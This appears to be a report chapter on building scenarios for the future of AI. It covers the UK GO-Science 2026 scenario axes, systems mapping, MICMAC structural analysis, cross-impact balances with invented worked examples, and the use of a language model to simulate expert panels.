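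The office asked members of the public what they thought of the five scenarios. Participants considered safety more important than capability, and held government and regulators responsible for it. The study was small and quick, as the office admits, and the experts had chosen the scenarios.

For *Examining the differential risk from high-level artificial intelligence and the question of control* (*Futures*, 2023), Kyle Kilian, Christopher Ventura and Mark Bailey surveyed specialists in the public and private sectors about the likelihood and impact of possible AI developments, to provide a basis for scenarios. The specialists were less certain about a future with a single powerful AI agent than about one with many interacting systems. They were also concerned about AI systems that seek influence or don't pursue the goals their designers intended.

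These ratings give a planner information that a vote for interesting scenarios leaves out, but they also bring back the probabilities that many scenario planners try to avoid. A rating for one development also doesn't show how likely it is to occur together with others. Two states may each have a 50 per cent chance and almost never occur at the same time.

### Six axes in 2026

GO-Science published its update in June 2026, keeping most of the framework but rewriting all the evidence. Four of the five scenarios have a clear predecessor in the old set, and the fifth, Augmented Growth, is new. There are now six axes, each scored from 1 to 5. The table gives the two ends of each axis and the scores of two scenarios. In Slow Burn, AI progress slows and causes less disruption than people expected. In Transformation Economy, progress continues and many office workers lose their jobs.

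| Axis | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 5 | Slow Burn | Transformation Economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Progress slows; AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones | AI outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities | 1 | 3 |
| Distribution and model access | A few companies and countries monopolise the most advanced AI | Many compete, and everyone can afford the best systems | 3 | 1 |
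| Security | AI often evades human control; severe misuse is widespread | AI acts as intended; failures and misuse are rarer and less severe | 4 | 4 |
| Adoption | Regular use, mostly for certain tasks and sectors, with tight limits on autonomy | AI runs through business and daily life, with much access and autonomy | 1 | 5 |
| Labour displacement | AI mainly assists workers and creates many new roles | AI mainly replaces workers and creates fewer new roles | 1 | 4 |
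| Global cooperation | Rivalry leads to fragmentation and conflict | Rivalry persists, but countries agree on shared AI standards | 3 | 1 |

The ends of each scale are relative to what GO-Science considers plausible by 2030. A score of 1 for capability still means AI systems well beyond those of today, and a score of 1 for adoption still means widespread use. A difference of one point means little. Slow Burn, for example, scores 3 for distribution in the report's narrative but 2 in an annex.

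In 2023, GO-Science included labour displacement in its axis for AI use. It later separated the two after comments from peer reviewers, so as not to confuse how widely people use AI with what it does to jobs. The Augmented Growth scenario would have had no clear position on the combined axis, because it scores 4 for adoption and only 2 for labour displacement. Displacement is low in this scenario because law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks.

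Treating adoption as a variable also helps planners handle the dispute over how fast AI will spread. In Slow Burn, AI spreads about as fast as electricity did in the early twentieth century. In Open Frontier, where cheap and freely downloadable models do well, it spreads at the pace of the internet, and in Augmented Growth at the pace of smartphones in the 2010s. In the remaining two scenarios it spreads faster than any of these. A ministry can test a policy against each historical comparison without first deciding which is correct.

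### Public opposition at both ends of Adoption

Public sentiment is one of five topics that GO-Science puts under adoption, but readers can infer very little about it from the adoption score. Slow Burn, which scores 1, has considerable opposition to AI. Populist parties campaign against it, which deters some organisations from using it, and some areas of healthcare, education and criminal justice do not use it. Populist parties also campaign against AI in Transformation Economy, which scores 5. There are large protests in that scenario, and AI has become the decisive political issue.

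Opposition to AI helps to keep adoption low in Slow Burn, whereas in Transformation Economy AI spreads rapidly and puts people out of work, which turns many of them against it. Open Frontier scores 3, the middle of the scale, and its public loves some applications and fears others. Augmented Growth and Take-Off both score 4. Trust in AI is reasonably high in Augmented Growth because public services have improved, but in Take-Off there are mass protests, while other people argue that conscious machines deserve rights.

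Public sentiment has no axis of its own in the GO-Science scenarios, so readers have to look for it in the narrative. This limits the design, because a factor without its own axis can't distinguish one scenario from another. None of the five scenarios describes a future in which AI is everywhere and people are content with it. The argument for separating jobs from AI use is that the two can change independently, and it applies equally to AI use and public sentiment.

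GO-Science also discusses attitudes under labour displacement, where it considers people's preference for dealing with other people. In one study it cites, 90 per cent of participants preferred advice they believed came from a human expert, even if they rated the AI's advice more highly. If this preference lasts, it could protect some jobs however capable AI becomes. Public attitudes therefore affect two axes, and a user who changes one score should probably change the other.

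In the GO-Science scenarios, the public can slow AI down, as it does in Slow Burn, but can't stop it. In its assumptions about what makes high adoption possible, GO-Science states that neither regulation nor a public backlash has prevented the course of events in any of the scenarios. A campaign group or an AI company that wanted to examine a future in which the public does stop AI would have to write its own scenario.

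### Limits of the UK scenarios

GO-Science describes its approach as a "deliberately techno-political framing". None of the six axes is mainly about social effects such as loneliness, inequality or the quality of work, although the narratives mention several of them. In Slow Burn, many young people depend on AI companions for friendship and romance, and lose some of their motivation to form relationships with people. This is a large social change in the scenario with the lowest score for adoption. A department for education or health that relied on the scores would see Slow Burn as the least disruptive future and might overlook it.

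The scenarios also assume that more capable AI generally leads to higher adoption, because reliable systems have more uses and earn more trust. The scores reflect this assumption. Adoption is 3 or less in both scenarios with a capability of 1, and 4 or 5 in the three with greater capability. GO-Science concedes that legal, organisational and cultural barriers might keep adoption low even if AI became very capable.

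The 2023 set had a future of that kind. Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 for capability and 2 for use, described powerful but unreliable models that anyone could download. GO-Science dropped it in 2026 because it overlapped with the predecessor of Take-Off, and merged its themes into Take-Off. Both older scenarios were about AI systems that people might fail to control, but the predecessor scored 5 for use, and Take-Off scores 4 for adoption. As a result, none of the current scenarios shows what happens if very capable AI exists and most of society makes little use of it. Those who argue that AI will diffuse slowly expect roughly that outcome, at least for a decade or two.

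The third limit is that the 2026 scenarios, like their predecessors, contain no policy intervention by the UK government. GO-Science had good reason to leave this out, since the government's choices belong among the plans to be tested. Other governments do act in the scenarios. In Take-Off, American AI companies have joined the state in a public-private partnership, and China has nationalised its AI sector.

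The result is a little strange in Transformation Economy, where AI is the deciding issue in British politics but the government does nothing about it. Officials are meant to supply the missing response, but they can't easily test a policy that voters force on them, because the scenarios treat every UK intervention as the planner's choice. GO-Science recognises part of this problem, saying that trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, particularly if it leads to significant government intervention, which the scenarios leave out.

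The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for its own use and turned one axis, AI capability, into a constant. It assumed highly capable AI because its question was how the health system would deploy and govern such systems. It reinterpreted the remaining axes to suit health policy, so that global cooperation, for instance, was partly about whether the UK builds its own AI or buys it from abroad. It then took the three scenarios that assume advanced AI and tested them in interviews with clinicians, regulators and others.

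All three have an adoption score of 4 or 5. The department left out Slow Burn and Open Frontier, the two scenarios in which public opposition or cultural expectations keep AI out of parts of healthcare.

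## Mapping the present as one connected system

The UK scenarios score adoption from 1 to 5, which shows how widely people use AI in each future, but not whether public opposition is limiting adoption or growing because of it. Some planners therefore argue that a team should map how the factors in today's situation affect one another before it chooses variables.

*Module 1*, from the Canadian government's foresight office, Policy Horizons Canada, describes a process in which a team first collects the assumptions behind current policy and puts them aside to test later. The team then scans for early signs of change, maps the system, picks the changes that could disrupt some part of the map, and only then writes scenarios. The office maps the system mainly because surprises can reach an organisation by pathways nobody there had noticed. A health ministry might follow AI companies closely, for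 example, and never ask what an electricity shortage would do to its diagnostic software. People can also keep only five to seven things in mind at once, so they argue more productively about a complicated system if they can point at a drawing of it.

For each future, the Canadian team chooses a general pattern of change, deduces from it what has happened to each driver, and then deduces the state of every element on the map. The map therefore mostly affects what a scenario has to cover, and doesn't by itself determine what happens in it. If public trust is on the map, even a scenario about robots has to cover it.

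### How a group draws a map

A group first sets the map's boundary, because the connections would otherwise go on without end. Policy Horizons warns that a narrow boundary, like a narrow focal question, usually helps people understand only the future they already expect.

Participatory systems mapping, a method developed by Pete Barbrook-Johnson and Alexandra Penn, begins with the outcomes that participants care about, called focal factors. According to CECAN's *Participatory Systems Mapping Resource Guide*, the method's developers now usually work with several focal factors. Participants then add whatever influences these outcomes or results from them. Each factor has to be something that can rise or fall, such as "public distrust of AI" rather than "the public", but nobody needs to have measured it.

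If a group puts several factors under one label, the label should still show what might change. Policy Horizons Canada's *Module 4* suggests grouping inequality, fundamentalism and intolerance under "social system stability" rather than "social issues".

The group then draws an arrow wherever one factor directly affects another, and gives it a sign. A plus means the two move in the same direction, as when distrust rises and falls with incidents, and a minus means they move in opposite directions. Newcomers often take plus to mean "good", and a facilitator who doesn't correct this early may have to redo half the map. Some groups also write a verb on each arrow. Policy Horizons Canada's participant handout *System Mapping* (2018) suggests "A funds B" and "X regulates Y", and allows 55 minutes for the whole exercise: 15 for listing the parts, 30 for connecting them, and 10 for influences from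 outside.

A chain of arrows that leads back to where it started forms a loop. In a reinforcing loop, an initial change leads to further change in the same direction, so growth leads to more growth and decline to more decline. In a balancing loop, the effects of the change push in the opposite direction. A loop is reinforcing if it has an even number of minus signs (including none) and balancing if it has an odd number.

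Participants will disagree about some arrows. One might say that regulation lowers adoption because compliance is expensive, while another says it raises adoption because hospitals only buy certified software. When the facilitator asks both to explain, the group may find that the map needs two routes, one through cost and one through buyers' confidence. If they still disagree, the group can mark the arrow as disputed and note both views. The disagreement is useful to a scenario team, since regulation might lower adoption in one future and raise it in another.

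### A small map of AI adoption

Here is an invented map with five factors and six arrows. A real one would have at least twenty factors.

| Arrow | Sign | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability → adoption | + | Better systems have more uses |
| Adoption → incidents | + | More use gives more occasions for failure |
| Incidents → distrust | + | People hear about the failures |
| Distrust → regulation | + | Voters demand rules |
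| Regulation → adoption | − | Rules delay or forbid some uses |
| Adoption → capability | + | Customers' money pays for research |

The map has two loops. In the first, capability raises adoption, which pays for more capability. This loop is reinforcing because it has no minus signs, and people usually have it in mind when they extend current trends. The second runs from adoption through incidents, distrust and regulation back to adoption, and is balancing because it has one minus sign.

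Public distrust leaves AI systems less capable than they would otherwise have been, even though no arrow on the map runs directly from distrust to capability. Distrust raises regulation, regulation lowers adoption, and lower adoption leaves less money for research. Many engineers, if asked, would say that distrust has no effect on what AI systems can do.

WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues mapped similar links in their 2026 project *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, tracing the feedback loops that connect capability development, public harm and regulatory constraint. They also turned their diagram into a simulation that plots how the main quantities change over time under parameters users set. Simulation makes the assumptions easier to challenge, but the modellers then have to put a number on every arrow in the diagram, including the one from public harm to regulation.

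### Counting indirect influence

Routes that are easy to trace by eye among five factors are impossible to trace that way among 60, and a factor with few direct arrows may look unimportant when it isn't. In a 1974 study of nuclear energy in France, Duperrin and the French foresight researcher Michel Godet proposed a way to deal with this. *Structural Analysis with the MICMAC Method & Actors' Strategy with MACTOR Method*, by Arcade, Godet and colleagues, explains the procedure.

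The group lists up to about 80 variables and writes a glossary so that everyone means the same thing by each. It then draws up a table with one row and one column per variable. For each cell, the group decides whether the row variable directly influences the column variable, and rates any influence as weak (1), average (2) or strong (3). For 70 variables, that is nearly 5,000 questions. In the authors' experience, groups find a direct influence in about a fifth of the cells.

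Adding up a row gives a variable's direct influence, and adding up a column gives its dependence on the others. To include indirect influence, the software multiplies the table by itself. If the cells contain only zeros and ones, squaring the table gives the number of two-step routes between each pair of variables, cubing it gives the number of three-step routes, and so on. The ranking of variables usually stops changing once the software includes routes of four or five steps.

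In the invented map, capability, incidents, distrust and regulation each have one outgoing arrow, so counting direct arrows ranks them equally. Counting all routes of up to three steps gives adoption 7, capability 5, regulation 5, distrust 4 and incidents 3. Capability and regulation stay equal however long the routes are, because each affects the rest of the map only through adoption. An engineer who thinks capability matters more would have to say which arrow is missing, perhaps one from capability straight to incidents, since a more capable system can do more damage.

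The method's developers also give an example from a study of an African country with 65 variables. When they included indirect influence, the nature and quality of state intervention rose from eighth to second place, and civil society's degree of expression from thirteenth to fifth. Rapid urbanisation fell from second to seventh, and the productivity of investments from third to tenth. A team that looked only at direct effects would therefore have underrated governance and civil society. This is one example, chosen by people who favour the method, so it doesn't show that social factors generally rise in this way.

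Arcade and colleagues plot each variable by influence and dependence. Upstream variables have high influence and low dependence, so they drive the system but little within it affects them. Downstream variables have low influence and high dependence, so they mostly reflect changes elsewhere. Variables that are high on both make the system unstable, because a change in one spreads to others and then feeds back to it. Adoption is one of these variables in the invented map.

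For scenarios, the developers recommend using the mapping to select the variables that are more cause than consequence. The team then extrapolates those that move more or less mechanically. For those that depend on what governments, companies or other actors do, the team considers several outcomes and combines them, as in morphological analysis.

A count of routes still contains no more information than the group put in. It leaves out signs, and a route that takes a month counts as much as one that takes twenty years.

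### How mapping adds futures

Suppose a team starts with capability and adoption and assumes, roughly as GO-Science does, that they rise together. It then has two futures, one with more of both and one with less of both. The team can use the map to find more futures in three ways.

Drawing the map can reveal factors that were missing from the checklist. The arrow from adoption to capability stands for money from customers, and once it is on paper, somebody is likely to ask who else pays for AI research. Armed forces and investors who can wait years for a return also do. Defence spending might well have been on a general list under "political", but nobody would have had a reason to connect it with hospitals' use of AI. The map shows it as a source of money for capability that doesn't depend on adoption.

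Mapping can also turn an assumed constant into a variable. The arrow from distrust to regulation holds only if a government responds to what voters want. A British team may take this for granted because it has always planned under governments that do. When the team has to justify the arrow, it can see that responsiveness might vary and define two states for it: parliament passes strict rules within two years of a major incident, or it doesn't.

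Finally, loops can reverse a trend. A team that extends the growth of adoption from 2026 to 2035 will project a continued rise. The balancing loop gives the team a reason to consider that adoption could rise, prompt regulation some years later, and then fall.

Together, these changes produce a future of high capability with low adoption, which the team's opening assumption excluded. Banks, hospitals and schools adopt AI quickly until 2029. Several serious failures follow, including one in which a triage system sends heart patients home. Distrust grows, and in 2031 parliament requires a licence for any AI system that makes decisions about people. By 2033 most organisations have withdrawn their systems. Models keep improving despite the withdrawals because defence ministries pay for new ones. In 2035, the best systems are far more capable than those of 2029, but most people rarely deal with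 one.

Without the defence money, lower adoption would reduce research budgets, and after some years capability would stagnate too. The futures with and without that money look almost identical in 2033, so a planner who wants to tell them apart should watch who is paying for research.

Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026) describes such reversals. In one of its four scenarios, Automation's Ripples and Riptides, adoption goes "2 steps forward, 1 step back". Organisations adopt AI amid hype, some drop it after scandals or rehire the staff they had dismissed, and many later adopt it again. Discussing another scenario, the office warns that one conspicuous failure could harm public trust in AI as Chernobyl harmed trust in nuclear energy. The report doesn't include a systems map, so readers can't tell whether these ideas came from mapping.

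The arrows and signs on a map don't determine how large a reversal will be or whether the system settles afterwards. Suppose a scandal pushes adoption ten points below its usual level. If each trip round the balancing loop returns half of the disturbance in the opposite direction, adoption rises five points above that level, then falls 2.5 below it, and soon settles. If each trip returns 1.2 times the disturbance, with the same map, the swings grow to 12 points and then to more than 14.

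*Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) derives a condition of this kind for public trust. In its model, a person's trust in the AI systems that public bodies use depends on other people's trust, the person's own initial trust, and the level of controversy. That level is a base rate plus the fading effects of earlier trust and earlier controversy. The strengths of all these links determine the factor by which a small disturbance eventually multiplies in each period (the spectral radius of the system's matrix). Trust recovers from a shock if this factor is below 1, and the disturbance grows if it is above 1.

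The usual level of trust doesn't enter this calculation, so a society with high trust can be fragile and one with low trust can be stable. Recovery is harder when controversies set off further controversies and when people remember them for a long time. The model is theoretical, and its parameters would have to be estimated for each setting. It also assumes that higher trust makes controversy more intense, because people pay more attention when a system they relied on fails. Still, it gives a scenario team a variable that few checklists would suggest, namely how long the public remembers a failure.

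### Linked variables in an essay on peace and war

*AI Futures* (Kingsley and Hall, 2024) applies systems thinking to AI and international security. The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a Swiss foundation that tries to prepare diplomats for coming scientific advances, published the essay. Kingsley and Hall object to treating AI, climate and conflict as separate, well-defined risks. They describe them as a "fluid set of ill-defined system variables" with many connections and several possible outcomes each. For example, food, water and energy crises may cause social unrest, and unrest may cause such crises.

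Their variables include competition between major powers, climate security, autonomous AI systems and quantum computing. They think the pivotal uncertainty is whether complexity and speed overwhelm leaders and institutions. They say thousands of scenarios are possible and describe three deliberately extreme ones for 2035. In Dark Ages, propaganda, cyberwar and economic stagnation reinforce one another. In Walled Gardens, states retreat behind their borders and build separate digital systems, though cheap local energy brings some of them relative calm. In Renaissance, fear of AI weapons and climate collapse leads the major powers to make new agreements.

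The Dark Ages scenario can be read as a mostly reinforcing loop, since conflict leads to more conflict. The Renaissance scenario depends on a balancing loop, in which danger grows until governments act to reduce it. Both scenarios begin with the same crises but differ in how institutions respond.

Kingsley and Hall also suggest that governments facing climate crises may take drastic steps to secure food, water and infrastructure, and may curb AI systems that use a lot of energy. Drought or failed harvests could then slow AI development even without public distrust of AI or an AI accident, a link that an exercise restricted to AI might well miss.

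A shorter version, GESDA's *AI Futures*, mentions that the scenarios draw on a library of simulation models that map high-impact variables and their interactions. But the essay doesn't present the map or state how strong any link is. A reader who doubts that a shared sense of danger leads to cooperation can't tell how much of the Renaissance scenario depends on that link. The essay is better evidence that thinking in linked variables produces ideas than that a particular map led to these three futures.

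### Costs, and what practitioners do about them

Critics usually complain that systems maps are unreadable. A participatory map may have 50 or 100 factors and several hundred arrows. In Public Policy Design's *From systems maps to system stories* (2025), policy designers at the UK's environment department say that such maps often make sense only to the people who made them, and cite the British government's well-known map of obesity as an example.

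The designers' remedy was to divide the map. In June 2023, they gave 36 colleagues, most of them new to the technique, 150 findings about farming and the countryside on printed cards and asked them to arrange these into maps. They then merged the maps and split the result into eight smaller, connected "system stories" with simple animations. They avoided the term "system mapping" throughout because it can put newcomers off. Participatory systems mapping has a comparable remedy called the submap, in which the team picks one factor and shows only what lies one, two or three steps upstream or downstream of it. The drawback of both remedies is that someone has to decide where to cut. In the invented example, a one-step submap around distrust would show incidents and regulation but leave out capability.

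A map also depends on who helps make it. Arcade and colleagues admit that the dominant specialists in a group can strongly bias the results, and that a group can agree and still be wrong. They recommend participants from many disciplines, interviews with outsiders and a steering committee to check the list of variables. They also recommend that no more than 12 people fill in the table, because discussion suffers in larger groups, but a group that small can't represent everyone AI affects.

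Some teams hold separate sessions instead. For *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), researchers used an entry in a public register of algorithms to draft a map of one system. They then held separate three-hour mapping workshops for people directly involved with the system and for people less directly affected, who wrote their changes on large paper copies. Separating the groups keeps insiders from correcting everyone else. However, both groups still started from the researchers' map, and it is easier to amend a map than to object to its subject.

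Mapping also takes time. The exercise in the Canadian handout takes less than an hour, but a full structural analysis takes three to six months, including two or three days to fill in the table. The developers estimate that about 80 per cent of the results confirm what the group already thought. They regard the surprising 20 per cent and the group's shared understanding as the main benefits. Futuribles, a French foresight organisation that offers the software, describes it as a tool for structuring collective thinking and wants to dissuade beginners from using such tools indiscriminately.

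The most serious objection to using a map for scenario work is that it can fix today's structure in place. Participants draw the links they know, and the team then imagines futures in which the factors change but the links don't. Structural analysis openly relies on the links being stable. Arcade and colleagues describe the web of relationships as "quite permanent", and concede that the scenarios they build by combining outcomes include no sharp breaks. Over thirty years, or over five years of rapid progress in AI, the links may change more than anything else.

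Practitioners reply that nobody should treat a map as finished. i2Insights' *Seven methods for mapping systems* (2023) describes maps as living documents that people can update. Policy Horizons calls them scaffolding for imagination and discussion, and expects participants to revise them as they learn. This is good advice for an organisation that keeps its map for years, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A team writing scenarios today needs a structure for 2035, and updating the map in 2030 will only give it the structure of 2030.

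A better reply is to draw a different map for each future. For *A Web-based Tool for Identifying Strategic Intervention Points in Complex Systems* (2016), 13 people from industry, local government and voluntary organisations built one map in a day. They then produced alternative structures for two scenarios, one in which producers grew an industry's raw material locally and one in which it came from elsewhere. A team with the invented AI map could do the same for a future in which governments pay for nearly all AI research. It would delete the arrow from adoption to capability, which would remove the reinforcing loop, so a public boycott of AI would no longer slow research.

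## Calculating which social and technical states support one another

A systems map helps a team trace how public distrust leads to regulation. It is less helpful for judging whether a distrustful public, fast progress in AI and a treaty between the great powers could coexist for long, because some influences favour that combination and others work against it. Cross-impact balance adds up these influences. The team scores how much each state of one variable favours or hinders each state of another, and a computer finds the combinations in which every state fits the rest. A pairwise consistency check rejects a future if any two of its states are judged incompatible, whereas cross-impact balance allows strong support from one variable to outweigh mild opposition from another.

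### Gordon and Helmer's probabilities

The method descends from cross-impact analysis, a probabilistic technique that Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed in 1966. They first used it in a card game that Kaiser Aluminum gave away as a promotional gift. Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, recalls that each card described an event and its probability, and that players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see which other events had become more or less likely.

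In the full method, experts estimate the probability that each event happens by a certain year, then estimate it again supposing, one at a time, that each of the other events happens. In one of Gordon's tables, an event has a 25 per cent chance, which rises to 60 per cent if another event occurs. Its odds go from 1:3 to 3:2, a factor of 4.5. A computer takes the events in random order, draws a random number to decide whether each one happens, and multiplies the odds of the others by the relevant factors. After many runs, the share of runs in which an event happened becomes its new probability.

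Planners can use the finished table to test a policy. In Gordon's illustration from the chemical industry, the chance of falling returns on conventional research is initially 20 per cent, but rises to 29 per cent if greater government intervention in innovation becomes certain.

People's probability estimates can contradict one another. Suppose event A has a 50 per cent chance and event B has a 60 per cent chance. Out of 100 possible futures, both must happen in at least 10 and at most 50, so the chance of A if B happens must be between 17 per cent (10 out of 60) and 83 per cent (50 out of 60). An expert who answers 5 per cent has to revise at least one of the three estimates. Gordon counts this kind of learning among the main benefits of the exercise. Jackson and Lawton (1976), in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, set out the conditions that a set of probabilities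 has to meet, and had misgivings about practice at the time.

The method also takes a lot of work. Forty events require 1,560 conditional probabilities, and Gordon warns that people may well fall asleep before they finish. He adds that nobody has proved that experts judge conditional probabilities more accurately than simple ones. I expect conditional probabilities to be even harder to judge for social factors. A specialist in public opinion may be confident that a treaty would make high trust in AI more likely, but have no idea whether it would raise the probability from 30 per cent to 40 or to 70.

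### How cross-impact balances work

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed cross-impact balances in 2001 and published the method in 2006. Critics of the older methods had objected that expert judgements couldn't support such complicated calculations. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) offers a simpler calculation without probabilities.

A team defines its variables and gives each a few states. Experts then judge how strongly each state directly promotes or restricts each state of the other variables, usually on a scale from −3 (strongly restricts) to +3 (strongly promotes), where 0 means no direct influence.

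To test a combination, the team takes one state of each variable and adds up the scores that these states give to every possible state. The combination is consistent if each chosen state scores at least as high as its alternatives. In symbols, let C<sub>ij</sub>(k, l) be the effect of state k of variable i on state l of variable j, and let z<sub>i</sub> be the state chosen for variable i. The combination is consistent if, for every variable j and every state l that it could take,

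Σ<sub>i</sub> C<sub>ij</sub>(z<sub>i</sub>, z<sub>j</sub>) ≥ Σ<sub>i</sub> C<sub>ij</sub>(z<sub>i</sub>, l).

A tie is good enough.

The experts score only direct influences, because the indirect ones emerge from the sums. Weimer-Jehle illustrates this with five acquaintances who each agree with a statement, disagree with it or are indifferent. Tom thinks highly of Helen, for example, and Ray tends to contradict Max. Only two of the 243 combinations are consistent, one in which everyone is indifferent and one in which Nancy and Max agree and the other three disagree. Tom and Ray have the same opinion in both cases, although neither influences the other directly.

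### A worked example with three variables

In an invented example about AI, the variables are the growth of AI capability (slow or fast), public trust in AI (low or high) and relations between the great powers (rivalry or agreement). The table gives the effect of each state on fast growth, high trust and agreement. Its effect on the opposite state (slow growth, low trust or rivalry) is the same number with the opposite sign. Weimer-Jehle recommends scores that sum to zero in this way because whatever promotes one state restricts its alternatives.

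| State | Effect on fast growth | Effect on high trust | Effect on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow growth | – | +1 | +1 |
| Fast growth | – | −1 | −2 |
| Low trust | −1 | – | +1 |
| High trust | +1 | – | 0 |
| Rivalry | +2 | −2 | – |
| Agreement | −2 | +2 | – |

Each score needs a reason. Rivalry speeds up capability growth because governments fund the race, while an agreement would probably limit the training of new systems. Fast growth makes governments reluctant to sign anything that might restrict them. Low trust slightly favours an agreement because worried voters want their leaders to make one.

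The combination of fast growth, low trust and rivalry is consistent because each state fits with the other two. Fast growth gets −1 from low trust and +2 from rivalry, a total of +1, while slow growth totals −1, so fast growth fits. High trust gets −1 from fast growth and −2 from rivalry, a total of −3, so low trust fits easily. Agreement gets −2 from fast growth and +1 from low trust, a total of −1, so rivalry fits too. The next table repeats the sums for all eight combinations.

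| Combination | Fast growth | High trust | Agreement | States that don't fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, low trust, rivalry | +1 | −1 | +2 | Slow growth, rivalry |
| Slow, low trust, agreement | −3 | +3 | +2 | Low trust |
| Slow, high trust, rivalry | +3 | −1 | +1 | All three |
| Slow, high trust, agreement | −1 | +3 | +1 | None |
| Fast, low trust, rivalry | +1 | −3 | −1 | None |
| Fast, low trust, agreement | −3 | +1 | −1 | All three |
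| Fast, high trust, rivalry | +3 | −3 | −2 | High trust |
| Fast, high trust, agreement | −1 | +1 | −2 | Fast growth, agreement |

The states support one another in only two combinations: a cautious world with slow growth, high trust and agreement, and a racing world with fast growth, low trust and rivalry.

Suppose one expert thinks worried voters matter much more in diplomacy, and raises the effect of low trust on agreement from +1 to +3. In the racing world, agreement now scores −2 + 3 = +1, so rivalry no longer fits and only the cautious world is left. (At +2 there would have been a tie, and the racing world would have survived.) The number of futures has fallen from two to one without any change in views about AI technology. It fell because of a single judgement about how far worried voters push governments towards a treaty, which political scientists could argue about for years.

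Many people would probably like a future with fast growth, high trust and agreement, but it is inconsistent under both sets of scores. Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues (2020), in *Socio-technical energy scenarios*, a review of experience with the method, acknowledge that excluding inconsistent futures may narrow a fruitful discussion. They suggest letting participants first describe the future they want, then using the method to find the obstacles. Here, the obstacles are that fast growth and agreement hinder each other, with a score of −2 in each direction. Anyone who wants this future has to think of a treaty that governments would sign during rapid progress and that would hardly slow AI development.

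### Whether the scores are too precise

A reader could object that the numbers are made up, because nobody has measured the effect of rivalry on AI capability as +2 or shown that it is twice as strong as the effect of public trust.

Weimer-Jehle proves that a team can double every score in the table, or add the same number to all the scores that one state gives to another variable's states, without changing the result. Only relative strengths matter, so the experts don't need to agree on what one point means in the outside world. But they do have to use the scale evenly, because the method adds up their scores. This assumes that two weak influences equal one moderate one and that a 2 from an economist means the same as a 2 from a specialist in public opinion, and either assumption could be wrong.

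Defenders can also point out that people who write scenarios from intuition weigh the same influences without writing them down. If the experts record a reason for each score, readers can see where they disagree. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues consider the completed table valuable in itself for this reason. But they quote Eric Kemp-Benedict, who has used the method, warning that its formal appearance can hide the influence of the experts' worldviews.

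The most useful precaution is to change the scores and see how the results change. A person can do this by hand in a few minutes for the invented example, but a table with 15 variables and three states each has 1,890 scores, so it requires a computer. A team that publishes a list of consistent scenarios should say which scores each scenario depends on. If it doesn't, I don't think readers should put much weight on a scenario's absence from the list.

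Another limitation is that each score describes the influence of one variable on one other, and more precise scores would not fix this. For example, low trust might lead to a treaty only where governments answer to voters. A third variable then changes the strength of the link, and adding that variable's own score to the total doesn't capture the change. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues say that such relationships are challenging to include and take a lot of experience to handle.

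### Turning storylines into model inputs

A consistent combination is only a list of states, so somebody has to write a storyline that explains how they fit together. If a ministry wants to estimate the effects on jobs or electricity demand, somebody also has to turn the storyline into numbers for a model.

Climate researchers have done this on the largest scale. Their Shared Socioeconomic Pathways are five narratives about how societies might develop this century: a turn to sustainability, a middle course, regional rivalry, deep inequality, and growth based on fossil fuels. Specialists converted each narrative into projections of population, education, urbanisation and economic output, which modelling teams then used to calculate energy use, land use and emissions. *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (Ross, 2026) cites the pathways as an example of combining narratives with quantitative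 models.

The narratives leave out new climate policy so that researchers can add different policies to the same society and compare the results. GO-Science left UK policy out of its AI scenarios for much the same reason. A shared set of narratives would be useful for AI because teams working on jobs, electricity and security could start from the same few imagined societies.

Researchers call the general approach Story-and-Simulation. They write storylines, convert them into input data and run the model. Ideally, they then revise the storylines, but Weimer-Jehle and colleagues found that teams rarely do. Their review covers 16 energy exercises, some of which used cross-impact balances for the storylines. Pregger and colleagues, for example, generated 1,725 storylines about Germany for statistical analysis and worked out four in detail. Other researchers have used cross-impact balances to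 re-examine older climate scenarios.

To convert each state into a number, the energy teams mostly asked experts to name a plausible value, though researchers in other fields have tried fuzzy sets, Bayesian networks and role-plays. Suppose a labour ministry wants to model the racing world from the example above and needs a figure for the share of firms that start using AI each year. One expert might translate "low trust" as 2 per cent of firms a year and another as 5 per cent. After ten years, 20 per cent of firms would be using AI under the first estimate and 50 per cent under the second, so the same storyline would produce very different employment forecasts.

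Storylines also leave many of a model's inputs undefined, so modellers have to choose values that match what one team called the "spirit" of the scenario. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues ask teams to at least explain how they turned the storyline into numbers and to publish those numbers. They also pass on a warning that if a team fixes every input so that the model reproduces the storyline exactly, the model can illustrate the storyline but can no longer reveal problems with it.

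### Expert panels, human and simulated

The results depend on who assigns the scores. Dominant participants can bias a table of scores as they can a systems map, and Weimer-Jehle and colleagues add that a consensus score may be a majority vote. One remedy is to have groups with different worldviews fill in separate tables and then compare the resulting scenarios. In the invented example, those who think voters drive treaties would get one consistent future, and those who doubt it would get two. A compromise score of +2 would hide this disagreement.

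But even one table takes a lot of time, and separate tables multiply the work. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Ross and Ross (2026) replace the human experts with a language model. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview play five experts on Germany's energy transition, in policy, technology, infrastructure, society and European affairs. They told the simulated experts to argue and not to agree too quickly, but to settle on one answer for each item.

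The panel chose 15 variables with three states each, including public acceptance and the strictness of climate policy. It also rated its confidence in each score from 1 to 5. Ross and Ross then ran the system 10,000 times from 2025 to 2050 in five-year steps, randomly varying each score, by more where confidence was low. They also added random shocks. The panel could write special rules too. One strengthens the effect of fast permitting on grid construction when public acceptance is high, which partly addresses the problem of third variables.

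The same language model then played ten stakeholders, such as industry, trade unions and households, who compared four pathways and picked one. Finally, it played three modelling specialists, who turned the chosen pathway into figures for carbon prices, technology costs and other inputs.

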